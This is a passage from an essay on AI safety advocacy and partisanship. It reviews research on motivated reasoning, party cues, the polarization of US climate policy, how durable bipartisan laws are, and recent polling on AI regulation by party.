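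Ability may even be an advantage when someone else offers a different interpretation. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Getting the Most Out of Replication Studies* describes an experiment in which researchers showed people competing readings of the same table, and the more numerate participants were more likely to correct themselves. AI safety researchers therefore have no special immunity to political bias, but they have good reason to invite critics.

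### Is one side more biased?

In experiments, liberals and conservatives show modest and almost equal bias toward findings that favor their side, which gives advocates little reason to choose a party for its reasoning. *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto, Liu and colleagues, 2019) combined 51 experiments with more than 18,000 participants. In a typical experiment, participants judged the quality of a study whose methods were always the same but whose result favored the left for some readers and the right for others. The correlation between people's politics and their judgments was 0.235 for liberals and 0.255 for conservatives, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

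Baron and Jost (2019) replied in *False Equivalence* that the experiments were unlikely to reveal a difference between liberals and conservatives, because the original researchers had mostly designed them for other purposes and had chosen topics and materials that would provoke both sides. They also objected that nobody can call a judgment biased without a standard for the right one. Citing other research on thinking styles, they argued that open-minded thinking is more common among American liberals.

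The first objection limits what we can conclude from the average, but it would still be risky to pick a party on the assumption that its members are immune to biased reasoning. *Ideologically biased evaluation of evidence* cites further work in which people on both the left and the right interpreted the same scientific data differently depending on whether the results suited them.

Equal bias wouldn't make the parties equally right about AI, either. Two people can be equally stubborn when only one of them is mistaken.

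### When the same study should divide people

Baron and Jost's point about standards applies to most of these experiments. Two people who disagree about an issue can reasonably disagree about the quality of a new study, even if neither cares which side wins.

Suppose Ana thinks there is a 90 percent chance that an AI model can help a novice build a biological weapon, and Ben thinks the chance is 10 percent. A new study reports that the model can't. Neither knows anything about the researchers, so both initially put the chance that the study is sound at 50 percent. A sound study gets the right answer 90 percent of the time, and a flawed one gets it 50 percent of the time.

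Ana and Ben should each update their estimate using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence. If the model is dangerous, the chance of a "safe" result from the study is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 30 percent. If the model is harmless, the chance is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 70 percent. Ana's estimate that the model is dangerous should therefore fall from 90 percent to about 79 percent (0.9 × 0.3 ÷ (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7)). The same calculation takes Ben's from 10 percent to about 5 percent.

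They should also revise their opinions of the study. Given Ana's beliefs, a sound study had only an 18 percent chance of reporting that the model was safe (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9), while a flawed study had a 50 percent chance, so she now thinks the study is probably flawed. Given Ben's beliefs, a sound study had an 82 percent chance of reporting this, so he trusts the study more than before.

| | Ana before | Ana after | Ben before | Ben after |
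|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the model is dangerous | 90% | 79% | 10% | 5% |
| Chance that the study is sound | 50% | 26% | 50% | 62% |

Ana and Ben both followed the rule perfectly, but a psychologist who asked them only about the study's quality would see Ana dismiss it and Ben praise it, which looks exactly like partisan bias.

Under the rule, Ana still had to lower her estimate at least a little. If three independent teams reported the same result, and she had the same initial doubts about each, her estimate should fall to about 41 percent. If she still said 90 percent, her prior belief could no longer explain that estimate.

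In *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) explain a problem for researchers who study such reasoning. An experimenter who switches a study's result changes both whether it suits the reader's party and whether it fits what the reader already believed. Glüer-Pagin and Spectre note that Ditto and colleagues themselves called this "an empirical catch-22". The prior belief might come from earlier partisan reasoning or from good evidence, and researchers can't tell which from the experiment.

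One partial solution is to ask people beforehand what they believe and adjust for their answers. When Stagnaro and colleagues did this, the effect of political identity fell only from 9.3 points to 8.1. This suggests that identity matters in its own right, but some of the remaining effect may still come from prior beliefs, because a short survey question measures them imperfectly. Participants also had to say what a table showed, not whether gun control works, so a prior belief that justified distrusting the table would not justify misreading it.

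In *The Fake News Effect* (2020), the economist Michael Thaler designed an experiment to separate motivated reasoning from the effect of prior beliefs. He asked people to estimate a politically sensitive number, such as a crime statistic, with a figure they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. A source that might be honest or lying then told them that the true number was higher, or that it was lower. Since both messages were equally plausible to them, neither should have changed how much they trusted the source. But people trusted the source more when the message suited their politics. Prior beliefs can't easily explain that, so some of the bias seems to be motivated.

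The two explanations are harder to separate outside the laboratory. Druckman and McGrath (2018) argue that Democrats and Republicans may disagree about climate change partly because they trust different sources, which may not involve rejecting unwelcome facts. A Republican who doubts a report on AI risk because an AI company funded it could be in the same position, and might listen to the same finding from someone they trust.

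### Partisans who change their minds

If politics really killed minds, partisans would ignore facts that helped the other side. Several lines of research show that they usually don't.

Some apparent disagreement about facts isn't sincere. Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, asked Democrats and Republicans factual questions with political overtones, such as how the economy had done under a particular president. The two parties gave very different answers, but the gap shrank by more than half when the researchers offered small payments for correct answers. It shrank by about 80 percent when they also paid a smaller amount for answering "I don't know". Apparently, many people had been giving answers that favored their party even though they didn't believe them, and some didn't know the answer.

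In *Motivated Responding in Studies of Factual Learning*, Khanna and Sood (2018) added payments to a task like Kahan's. The bias shrank when people could earn money by accurately reporting what the table showed. But those who accurately reported an unwelcome result then became more likely to doubt the study's credibility, a pattern Khanna and Sood compared to whack-a-mole.

Another once-popular idea was the "backfire effect", in which correcting people's false beliefs makes them hold those beliefs more strongly. It came from a 2010 experiment by Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler in which conservatives read that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction and became more convinced that it did. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, Wood and Porter (2019) tested for it on 52 issues, in five experiments with more than 10,100 people, and didn't find it on any of them. People generally moved toward the facts,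 including on issues where their party had a strong interest in the other answer.

People can accept a factual correction without changing their votes. Nyhan, Reifler, Wood and Porter later worked together on *Taking Fact-Checks Literally But Not Seriously?* (2020), in which they showed people corrections of claims Donald Trump had made during the 2016 campaign. Trump's supporters came to hold more accurate beliefs but thought no less of him. An advocate might likewise convince a Republican voter that AI models can deceive their users, but the voter might still support a president who opposes regulation.

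Arguments about policy seem to work similarly. In *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022), the political scientist Alexander Coppock reanalyzed many survey experiments and found that reading an argument usually moves people on both sides a little in the direction it favors. If, for example, 70 percent of Democrats and 40 percent of Republicans support a law on AI, a good argument might raise those numbers to 74 and 44. The gap between the parties would stay the same, so observers who look only at the gap may conclude that nobody was persuaded.

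This is hard to reconcile with the students who became more extreme in Taber and Lodge's experiments. Guess and Coppock looked for the same kind of backlash in three large survey experiments on gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty, and didn't find it. Their experiments were larger, so they deserve more weight. Their result doesn't contradict Taber and Lodge's other findings, because someone can rate an opposing argument as weak and still move slightly toward it.

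In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), about 2,300 Americans talked to an AI model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 presidential election. Likely Trump voters who talked to the pro-Harris model moved 3.9 points toward Harris on a 100-point scale, and likely Harris voters who talked to the pro-Trump model moved about 1.5 points toward Trump. The 3.9-point shift was about four times the effect researchers had measured for political advertisements in earlier elections. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, voters who opposed the model's candidate moved by about 10 points.

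The models persuaded people mainly with facts and evidence, and were less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using any. Some of their claims were false, and in all three countries, models arguing for right-leaning candidates made more false claims. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain and found that the most persuasive models made the most factual claims per conversation but also tended to be less accurate.

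These experiments are good evidence that partisans will listen to the other side, at least in private conversation, but much weaker evidence that they can tell good arguments from bad ones.

### What this means for professional advocates

Hardly any of this research was on people who work in politics, and there seem to be no comparable experiments on AI safety advocates. Advocates differ from survey volunteers in ways that could make them more or less biased. They know more and feel more strongly, and both traits were associated with greater bias among Taber and Lodge's students. They may also lose colleagues or funding if they break with their side. But they have more reason than ordinary voters to judge an AI bill accurately, because a mistake may waste years of their work.

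The nearest evidence is mixed. Banuri, Dercon and Gauri (2019), in *Biased Policy Professionals*, gave a version of the skin cream puzzle to staff of the World Bank and Britain's Department for International Development. Their job is to use evidence impartially, yet they too misread data that conflicted with their political views. In *The Role of Evidence in Politics* (2019), Baekgaard and colleagues tested 954 Danish politicians and found the same kind of bias. The researchers had expected more evidence to reduce the bias, but it made the politicians rely more on what they already thought.

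In *“Ideology” or “Situation Sense”?* (2016), Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues asked judges, lawyers, law students and members of the public to interpret laws in politically charged cases. The public split according to their values, but the judges mostly agreed with one another. On questions outside the law, such as the risks of climate change, the judges were as divided as everyone else. Training and professional norms may protect people's judgment on the specific task they practice. Advocates have no equivalent protection when they decide which bill to support, because their profession trains them to argue for one side.

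None of these experiments compared people before and after they joined a party or a campaign. They show that people misjudge evidence that conflicts with their politics or beliefs, but they don't show that an advocate's judgment would get worse if they started working only with Democrats. Staying neutral between the parties might not help much, because someone who has spent ten years warning that AI could cause human extinction has a strong prior belief and a reputation to protect even if they favor neither party.

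The experiments support checks on reasoning more than they support staying out of politics. Printing percentages helped ordinary participants, and showing competing interpretations helped numerate ones. In another experiment, Banuri and colleagues reduced some of policy professionals' biases by letting them discuss problems together. Raemon's independent evaluators would give a political bloc a similar check, provided the evaluators didn't all start with the same beliefs.

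### The evolutionary explanation

Yudkowsky's explanation for all this was that political arguments could be a matter of life and death for our ancestors. Experiments can't test that directly, but they can test whether people are quick to notice who is on whose side. In *Constituents of political cognition* (2015), Pietraszewski, Curry and colleagues showed people a political discussion and later asked who had said what. Participants tended to confuse speakers from the same party with each other, which means they had been sorting them by party without being told to. When the speakers' party was clear, participants also sorted them less by race. The researchers concluded that the mind has a system for tracking alliances and treats parties as one kind of alliance.

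This fits Yudkowsky's account but doesn't establish it. People can notice alliances without reasoning badly because of them, and they could learn to notice parties by growing up in a country that has them. Kahan's explanation relies only on present-day incentives, since people gain friends by agreeing with their group and lose nothing by being wrong about gun control. Yudkowsky's account also treats politics as special, so it doesn't easily explain why Yu and Opfer found a similar bias about skin cream.

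In *Why Do Humans Reason?*, Mercier and Sperber (2011) offer a rival evolutionary account, arguing that reasoning evolved mainly to help people persuade others and judge others' attempts to persuade them. If so, people should be lazy critics of their own arguments and much better critics of everyone else's, on any subject. That would explain the skin cream result and the benefits of discussion. It would also count against Yudkowsky's suggestion that people apply their rationality to politics "individually", because a person thinking alone has nobody to point out their mistakes.

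## How an issue becomes tied to a party, and what that does to it

People who want to keep AI safety out of party politics often argue that advocates will struggle to get lasting laws passed if their cause is identified with one party. This argument assumes that voters take some of their opinions from politicians, and that the resulting divide either loses the cause votes in Congress or makes its laws more likely to be repealed. Researchers have good evidence that voters follow their parties to some extent. The evidence about laws is more mixed, partly because a party can pass a very large law on its own and then lose much of it.

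### How far voters follow a party cue

The best-known experiments on party cues are in *Party Over Policy* (Cohen, 2003). Cohen, a psychologist, recruited students with firm party loyalties and strong feelings about welfare, and told them the study was about memory. They read what looked like a newspaper report on a state welfare plan. One version of the plan was at least as generous as any real American program, offering a family with one child almost $800 a month, full medical insurance and two years of college tuition. The other was at least as harsh as any real program, offering $250 a month with no food stamps and a lifetime limit of 18 months. Some students read that 95 percent of House Democrats and 10 percent of House Republicans supported the plan, and others read the reverse.

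The table shows the average support among the 72 students whose answers Cohen analyzed, on a scale from 1 (extremely opposed) to 7 (extremely in favor).

| | Liberal students | Conservative students |
|---|---|---|
| Generous plan, Democrats in favor | 5.22 | 2.38 |
| Harsh plan, Democrats in favor | 5.70 | 3.00 |
| Generous plan, Republicans in favor | 3.75 | 6.13 |
| Harsh plan, Republicans in favor | 2.55 | 4.86 |

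Conservatives rated the generous plan 6.13 when Republicans backed it and the harsh plan 3.00 when Democrats did. Without endorsements, students rated the plans as their politics would predict. In a later experiment, 28 conservatives compared two such plans side by side. Those who saw no party labels preferred the harsh plan, 4.71 to 3.00. Those told that Republicans backed the generous plan and Democrats the harsh one preferred the generous plan, 5.00 to 3.57.

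Students who saw the labels remembered about as many details of the plans as those who didn't, and said they had read just as closely. They also denied that their party had influenced them much. Cohen thinks a party label changes what people take a policy to be. A Republican may picture a job training program as teaching useful skills if the party supports it, and as a handout if the party opposes it.

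Cohen expected this to happen mainly when a policy's merits are unclear and people think their party's values are relevant to it. Voters already know what they think of abortion, so a party label should matter less there. Few voters have an opinion about whether AI companies should report safety incidents to the Commerce Department, so a label could matter a lot.

But Cohen tested only a few dozen students at a time, chose them for their loyalty, and told them that the parties were almost unanimous. In the first experiment, the reports also quoted politicians arguing for and against the plan, so some students may have been responding to the arguments. To check this, Cohen gave 29 liberals the generous plan without quotations, either alone or with the news that Democrats opposed it. Support was 5.20 among students who saw the plan alone and 4.07 among those told of the opposition. The effect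 was still clear, though the second group ended up roughly neutral rather than hostile.

Donald Trump had taken both liberal and conservative positions on the same issues, so political scientists could use his statements to test the effect of real endorsements. *Does Party Trump Ideology* (Barber and Pope, 2018) asked 1,300 Americans about policies on these issues. In one question, quoted in BYU News' *Does political party trump ideology*, some participants read that Trump supported a minimum wage above $10 an hour and were then asked whether they did too. Other participants heard about a conservative statement from Trump, or nothing about him. Many people moved toward the position they had heard Trump held. Strong Republicans and self-described conservatives were among the most likely to follow him, even when the position was liberal.

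Barber and Pope's follow-up, *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking* (2023), asked 978 people how much they cared about 20 issues and, some weeks later, what their positions were. When Republicans heard that Trump had taken a liberal position, those who cared least about the issue moved toward it by the equivalent of 16 people in 100 switching from opposition to support. Among those who cared most, it was about 11 in 100. The margins of error overlap, so the size of the difference is uncertain. When Trump's position was conservative, the people who cared most moved further than those who cared least. Caring about an issue seems to protect people mainly from cues that go against their party's usual views. Republican voters have had little time to settle on a conservative view of AI regulation, so it is hard to say whether a statement from Trump about it would act as a liberal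 or a conservative cue.

Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023) tested whether people who know their leader's position still listen to arguments against it, which none of the experiments above did. Their study, *Partisans’ receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*, used 24 policy issues and 48 short persuasive messages. In September 2021, more than 5,000 Republicans who had voted for Trump and Democrats who had voted for Joe Biden each gave their views on five of the issues. Before answering, they saw their leader's position, a message arguing against that position, both, or neither. For example, some Republicans read that the CIA had found waterboarding rarely produced reliable intelligence, and some of those also learned that Trump supported waterboarding.

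The leaders' positions often moved people more than the messages did, but the messages worked about as well on people who knew that their leader disagreed. Suppose a Republican's support for an AI law starts at 4 on a seven-point scale, a good argument raises it by 0.3, and Trump's opposition lowers it by 0.5. The results suggest that someone who heard both would end up at about 3.8, because the two effects add together. If loyalty stopped people from responding to arguments, that person would end up at 3.5.

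Brailey and Kelly (2024), in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*, reanalyzed the data and got the same result, but they didn't repeat the experiment. A more important limit, mentioned in MIT's announcement, *Research finds Americans are more receptive to counter-partisan messages than previously thought* (2023), is that participants learned the leader's position without the justifications and talking points that partisan media normally supply. Outside the experiment, a voter who hears a senator's case for an AI law may also hear many commentators argue that it would help China.

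The later experiments therefore support Cohen's finding that party cues change opinions, but they cast strong doubt on the idea that a cue overrides everything else. Cues in ordinary news also seem weaker than the ones in Cohen's reports. Skytte, in *The effect of real-news party cues*, prepared versions of 70 real articles about political proposals, with and without the parties' positions, and showed them to 12,177 Americans. The cues had mostly modest effects. Tappin and McKay (2026), in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*, found that giving people information about a policy weakens party cues, but getting them to think harder does not. An advocate would do better to explain what a bill requires than to ask voters to set politics aside.

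Voters are also less swayed by their party's position when they suspect the motive behind it. In three other survey experiments, people followed their party less when they learned that it had taken its position because of lobbying and campaign donations. This finding gives some support to Guardrails Alliance's campaign against AI industry money.

All of these experiments measured the effect of one or two messages within minutes. No experiment can reproduce the hundreds of times a voter may hear the same cue over twenty years. The political history of climate change in the United States is the closest thing to a test of such repetition, and AI safety advocates already cite it as a warning.

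### The climate precedent

Before Republicans became the party of climate skepticism, many of them supported environmental action. George H. W. Bush promised during the 1988 presidential campaign to fight the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect". In 1990, Congress strengthened the Clean Air Act by votes of 89 to 10 in the Senate and 401 to 25 in the House, and Bush signed the bill, which included a market in pollution permits to reduce acid rain. In 1992, Bush signed the United Nations climate treaty, and the Senate approved it without a roll-call vote. Pollsters at the time found only small differences between the parties' voters on global warming.

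In 1997, Gallup found that about half of both Democrats and Republicans thought the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008, about three-quarters of Democrats thought so, but only about four in ten Republicans did. In 2020, 78 percent of Democrats but only 21 percent of Republicans told the Pew Research Center that dealing with climate change should be a top priority for the president and Congress. Pew and Gallup asked different questions, so their numbers aren't directly comparable, but the gap between the parties had clearly become very large.

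Between 1997 and 2008, Democrats' views shifted much more than Republicans'. The scientific evidence was getting stronger, so much of the early divide came from Democratic voters accepting it while acceptance among Republican voters stayed flat or fell slightly. An advocate who aimed only to keep the gap small would have counted the Democrats' shift as a failure.

Politicians were slower to split along party lines at first. In 1997, the Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution against any climate treaty that exempted developing countries, so both parties opposed what became the Kyoto Protocol. Republican senator John McCain wrote a bill with Democrat Joe Lieberman to cap emissions, which failed by 43 votes to 55 in 2003, and McCain still supported a cap as the Republican presidential nominee in 2008. The House passed a cap in 2009 by 219 to 212, with only eight Republicans in favor, and the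 Senate never voted on it. The next year, Bob Inglis, a Republican congressman from South Carolina who had proposed a carbon tax, lost his primary by 71 percent to 29. Inglis had also annoyed conservatives in other ways, such as voting to bail out the banks, but other Republicans took his defeat as a warning.

### Who split the parties on climate?

The most familiar explanation for the partisan divide over climate change is that industry caused it. Fossil fuel companies and their allies funded groups that disputed the science, and a 1998 plan drafted by a team at the American Petroleum Institute defined victory partly as getting ordinary citizens to recognize "uncertainties" in climate science. Conservative think tanks spread much of this message. Jacques, Dunlap and Freeman (2008) examined 141 books skeptical of environmental problems and linked more than 92 percent of them to such think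 tanks.

If industry was mainly responsible for the split, environmentalists could not have prevented it by being more polite to Republicans, but they might have by exposing the funding sooner or recruiting companies that stood to gain from regulation. They did try recruiting companies. In 2007, General Electric, DuPont and other large companies joined environmental groups in calling for a cap on emissions. The 2009 House bill borrowed heavily from their proposals, but only eight Republicans voted for it.

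Many conservatives may instead have been reacting to the remedies, because limiting emissions seemed to require taxes, regulation and international agreements, which they already disliked. In *Solution Aversion* (2014), Campbell and Kay told people that scientists expected temperatures to rise by 3.2 degrees, and described a possible response. Only 22 percent of Republicans accepted this forecast when the response was regulation, such as a tax on emissions, compared with 55 percent when it relied on the free market and green technology. Democrats' answers hardly changed, but in a similar experiment liberals played down the danger of violent burglaries when the proposed solution was looser gun laws.

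Climate advocates did offer remedies that conservatives could accept. The emissions cap that the House passed in 2009 relied on tradable permits, like George H. W. Bush's acid rain program, but Republican politicians attacked it as a tax. By then, who proposed the policy may have mattered more than its design. Most AI safety proposals also need a regulator, which makes them harder for conservatives to accept. But conservatives already accept a strong government role in national security, and some AI rules fit there.

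Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula (2020) argue in *Party Cues in the News* that Republican voters became skeptical of climate change partly in reaction to Democratic politicians. They combined nearly 200 polls taken between 1986 and 2014 with a computer analysis of news coverage, and found that skepticism rose and fell with messages from party politicians, especially Democrats. Their experiment with 3,000 people also gave some direct evidence that these messages were a cause.

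An essay from the Breakthrough Institute, an environmental think tank that favors technological solutions, makes the same case against the usual story about industry. Even conservative news outlets were less uniformly skeptical than people assume, and Republicans overwhelmingly heard about the dangers of climate change from politicians they opposed, most prominently Vice President Al Gore in the 1990s.

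Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, found that conservatives who followed the news closely were more skeptical of climate change, but following the news had no effect on whether they accepted evolution. A general distrust of science should have produced the same pattern on both issues, so something they heard in the news was making the difference, although the comparison doesn't show whether it came from Democrats they disliked or from conservatives they trusted. *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (2021) likewise treats political leaders as central to the split, and warns that voters may follow their signals "mechanically".

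Timing weakens the case against Democrats. Democratic politicians talked most about climate change when a treaty or a bill was under discussion, which is also when industry campaigned hardest and Republican leaders had most reason to object. A count of news stories can't easily separate the effects of these influences. It would also miss any influence that industry had through donations to Republican candidates. Merkley and Stecula's experiment helps, but reading a cue in a survey is very different from living through twenty years of politics.

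Evidence from the COVID pandemic is similar, though. *Endorsements vs. information* reports on ten experiments, with more than 85,000 people, that researchers ran with health authorities to test messages about vaccines and masks. Endorsements from partisan figures often made people less willing to get vaccinated, and one from Trump widened the divide between the parties. Expert guidance and plain information often helped, and rarely divided people by party.

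If Merkley and Stecula are right, environmentalists needed more messengers like McCain and fewer like Gore. They could have given Republicans more of the credit and relied more on scientists than on politicians as spokespeople. But they had little power to stop Gore, a sitting vice president, from talking about a subject on which he had written a best-selling book. AI safety groups can likewise choose whom to invite to a press conference, but they can't stop Bernie Sanders from introducing a bill.

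These explanations are probably all partly true. Industry had a motive to oppose regulation, conservatives had reasons to listen to industry, and because Democrats led on the issue, it was easier for conservatives to see it as the other side's cause. Advocates' behavior had much effect only on the last of these.

### Countries where the split stayed small

Hornsey, Harris and Fielding (2018) surveyed people in 25 countries and found that conservative views were linked to climate skepticism more strongly and consistently in the United States than in any other country surveyed. The link was weak in most of the others. Conservatism therefore doesn't automatically lead people to reject climate science, and an issue that divides the parties in one country can be fairly uncontroversial in another.

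When two parties both want to own an issue, they can compete by promising more action on it, as Britain's did on climate change. In 2006, the Conservative leader, David Cameron, wanted to modernize his party's image and joined the campaign group Friends of the Earth in demanding a climate law from the Labour government. Two years later, the House of Commons passed the Climate Change Act by 463 votes to 3. Democrats who hope to own AI safety usually assume that Republicans will respond by opposing it rather than by competing in this way.

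Even that consensus ended in October 2025, when the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the act, but by then it had been in force for almost 17 years. Australia's carbon price lasted only two. A Labor government introduced it in 2012 against fierce opposition from the conservative parties, which won the next election and abolished it.

These cases fit the idea that laws supported by both parties last longer, but they can't prove it because the countries differ in too many other ways. For instance, Australia exports a great deal of coal, while Britain had closed most of its mines by 2008. The Conservatives might have opposed a British law that threatened as many jobs as Australia's did.

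### Passing a law and keeping it

The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, the largest climate law in American history, passed without any Republican votes. It provided roughly $370 billion for clean energy and other climate measures. Vice President Kamala Harris broke a 50–50 tie in the Senate, and the House passed it by 220 to 207. If environmentalists had insisted on Republican co-sponsors, they would have got nothing on that scale. The claim about lawmaking is wrong if it means that a cause backed by only one party can't win.

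Democrats could pass the climate provisions as a budget measure, with a bare majority, because most of them were taxes and spending. Most AI safety rules could not pass that way, so advocates who choose a party would have a harder time in Congress than climate campaigners did, unless that party won 60 Senate seats or changed the Senate's rules.

Democrats had also tried to make the law hard to repeal. Its subsidies attracted factories to many Republican districts, and in 2024, 18 House Republicans asked their leaders not to abolish all the tax credits. But in July 2025, Republicans passed a large budget bill, again with a tie-breaking vote in the Senate and no support from the other party. Only two House Republicans opposed it. The bill ended the credits for buying electric cars that September and cut short those for wind and solar power. It largely spared the credits for nuclear power, geothermal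 energy and grid-storage batteries, which had more Republican support.

Congress had meanwhile passed a less famous climate law in December 2020, with votes from both parties. It ordered a gradual 85 percent cut in hydrofluorocarbons, refrigerants that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide. Trump signed it as part of a huge spending bill. In September 2022, weeks after the party-line vote on the Inflation Reduction Act, the Senate approved a treaty on the same chemicals by 69 votes to 27, with 21 Republicans in favor. The 2025 budget law took back some unspent money for carrying out the cuts but left the cuts in place.

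One surviving law and one half-repealed law are a small sample. Berry, Burden and Howell (2010) studied federal domestic programs created since the early 1970s and found that Congress was more likely to cut or end a program if its own party makeup had shifted since the program began. That supports the worry about repeal, but there are prominent exceptions, such as the Affordable Care Act. It survived the Republicans' main repeal attempt in 2017 by one Senate vote, when millions of people already depended on it for health insurance.

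An AI safety law would have fewer such defenders, because nobody receives a monthly check from an incident-reporting rule and people rarely notice a disaster that didn't happen. Solar panels also keep working after the subsidy that paid for them is repealed, while a repealed testing requirement leaves very little apart from any habits that companies choose to keep. Still, someone who expects the greatest danger within the next few years might accept a strict law that lasts only three. For them, waiting for a second party's support could easily do more harm than a later repeal.

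Votes from both parties don't guarantee that a president will carry out a law. In 2021, 19 Republican senators joined Democrats in voting for an infrastructure bill that included money for electric-car chargers. In early 2025, the Trump administration held up the charger money for months, even though the law was still in force.

### What a president's support does to a bill

For *Beyond Ideology* (2009), political scientist Frances Lee analyzed about 8,600 Senate votes between 1981 and 2004. Nearly 4,000 of them were on subjects with no obvious liberal or conservative side, such as whether NASA should send people to Mars. The parties opposed each other on about a third of these votes when the president had taken no position, and on more than half when the president had taken one.

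Lee's explanation is that legislators in the same party share an interest in how the president looks to voters. A president's success helps the president's party at the next election, so the other party has a reason to resist even a proposal it might otherwise like. This process differs from the one in Cohen's experiments because the senators don't need to be confused about what the bill does.

Presidents don't choose their causes at random, and some of these bills would probably have divided the parties anyway. Comparing votes on similar subjects only partly solves this problem. A president's support makes a party fight more likely but not certain. President Joe Biden publicly championed the 2021 infrastructure bill, and it still passed the Senate by 69 to 30.

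If Trump endorsed an AI safety bill, Barber and Pope's results suggest that many Republican voters would come to support it, but Lee's suggest that some Democratic legislators would become warier of it. Advocates can't ignore Trump, because he could veto a bill that passes the new Democratic Congress. He might help most by signaling privately that he would sign the bill.

### Most laws still pass with votes from both parties

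*Non-Party Government* (2019), by James Curry and Frances Lee, examined the votes on every law Congress enacted from 1973 to 2016. The majorities that passed laws in recent years were nearly as bipartisan as those of the 1970s, even though the parties had grown much further apart. This was also true of landmark laws, so the finding wasn't just a result of agreement on minor ones.

Curry and Lee also tracked majority parties' stated legislative priorities since 1985. The united parties of recent years failed to pass theirs somewhat more often than the looser parties of the 1980s and 1990s. When a majority party succeeded, it usually had support from most of the other party in at least one chamber and from at least one of that party's top leaders.

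This is the best general evidence for a cross-party strategy, but it is easy to overinterpret. Curry and Lee counted bills that became law. The Senate's 60-vote rule blocks most bills that only one party supports, so the bills that pass will look bipartisan whatever advocates do. The finding implies that advocates will probably need votes from both parties, but it doesn't show that those votes are available for the bill they want, or that a weaker bill with both parties' support would reduce the risk enough to be worth having.

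### "Secret Congress"

In their 2021 essay *The Rise and Importance of Secret Congress*, the writers Matthew Yglesias and Simon Bazelon argued that the parties cooperate quite well on subjects that get little public attention. They called this cooperation "Secret Congress." Once an issue becomes a major national story, each side's voters start to care who wins and begin to see compromise as surrender. The refrigerant law is the kind of case they had in mind. Hardly anyone outside the industry had heard of it, so Republican senators didn't have to defend a vote for climate action to angry primary voters.

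Anton Leicht and others who want to keep AI safety out of the spotlight can use the thesis to explain how a bill might pass. The evidence for it is suggestive at best. It consists mainly of examples and Lee's work on presidents, which measured whether a president had taken a position, not how much attention a bill got. Causation could also run the other way, because journalists write about fights and give little coverage to a bill that both parties like. Keeping a controversial bill quiet therefore might not make it less controversial.

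This thesis has major counterexamples. In 2022, Congress passed a gun safety law, by 65 to 33 in the Senate, a month after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Public attention made that law possible. The infrastructure bill was also national news for months. A more defensible thesis is that low attention helps when politicians already have reasons to agree, and that high attention can help when it makes doing nothing embarrassing.

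Quiet lawmaking can also give industry more influence, which is easy to miss in Yglesias and Bazelon's examples. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), political scientist Pepper Culpepper studied the rules on corporate takeovers in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands, and concluded that business usually gets what it wants when voters aren't paying attention. Lobbyists know the details, and politicians have little to gain from defying them. The refrigerant law passed quietly with the support of the companies it regulated, which already made substitutes. The leading AI companies might support a quiet safety law too, but they would have a great deal of say over what was in it.

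The Corporate Transparency Act was a harder test. It required millions of American companies to tell the Treasury who really owned them, a requirement small-business lobbyists had fought for years. Its supporters in both parties attached it to the annual defense bill. Trump vetoed the bill for unrelated reasons, but Congress overrode him, and it became law on January 1, 2021. In March 2025, Trump's Treasury announced it would no longer enforce the requirement against American companies. Few voters noticed either the law's passage or the end of its enforcement.

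## How partisan AI safety has become in the United States

Most American voters in both parties want rules for AI. The parties' national leaders disagree with each other much more than their voters do, although each party's politicians are also divided among themselves. Partisanship should therefore be measured separately for voters and politicians.

Issue polarization means that the parties' voters or politicians move to opposite positions on an issue, so a gap in support between the parties isn't enough to show it. If 80 percent of Democrats and 58 percent of Republicans want more regulation, a senator from either party who votes for it is doing what most of their party's voters want.

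### What voters want

Pollsters have asked people whether they worry about AI, what rules they want for it and how fast it should be developed, and a person's answer to one question doesn't determine their answers to the others. Someone may worry about AI but doubt that regulators can help, or want safety tests without wanting companies to slow down.

Surveys have measured worry about AI in different ways. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports a Pew Research Center survey on whether the increased use of AI made people more concerned than excited. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) asked how risky AI was for society. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) gives the share of people who called AI's risks "very serious" in a September 18–21 poll for The Economist.

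Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports whether respondents thought the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. *Trump and AI* (2026), a poll, asked 1,007 likely voters on September 15–16 whether they put safety or innovation first. The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, asked about guardrails, according to Cawley's *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* (2026).

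The polling center AP-NORC asked 2,140 adults on September 24–28 whether AI was developing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right speed (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Politico asked people to imagine that they were developing AI and saw signs it could destroy humanity. They could carry on, or stop and hope other companies did the same (Wilkins, 2026, *Democrat and Republican Politicians Are Both Terrified*).

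| Answer | Date | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI (Anderson and Bishop) | June 2025 | 51% | 50% | 1 |
| AI is at least somewhat risky for society (University of Wisconsin–Madison) | July 2026 | 85% | 84% | 1 |
| AI needs guardrails (Cawley) | June 2026 | 82% | 77% | 5 |
| Safety matters more than innovation (*Trump and AI*) | September 2026 | 80% | 73% | 7 |
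| Would stop building AI (Wilkins) | September 2026 | 66% | 55% | 11 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | June–July 2026 | 80% | 58% | 22 |
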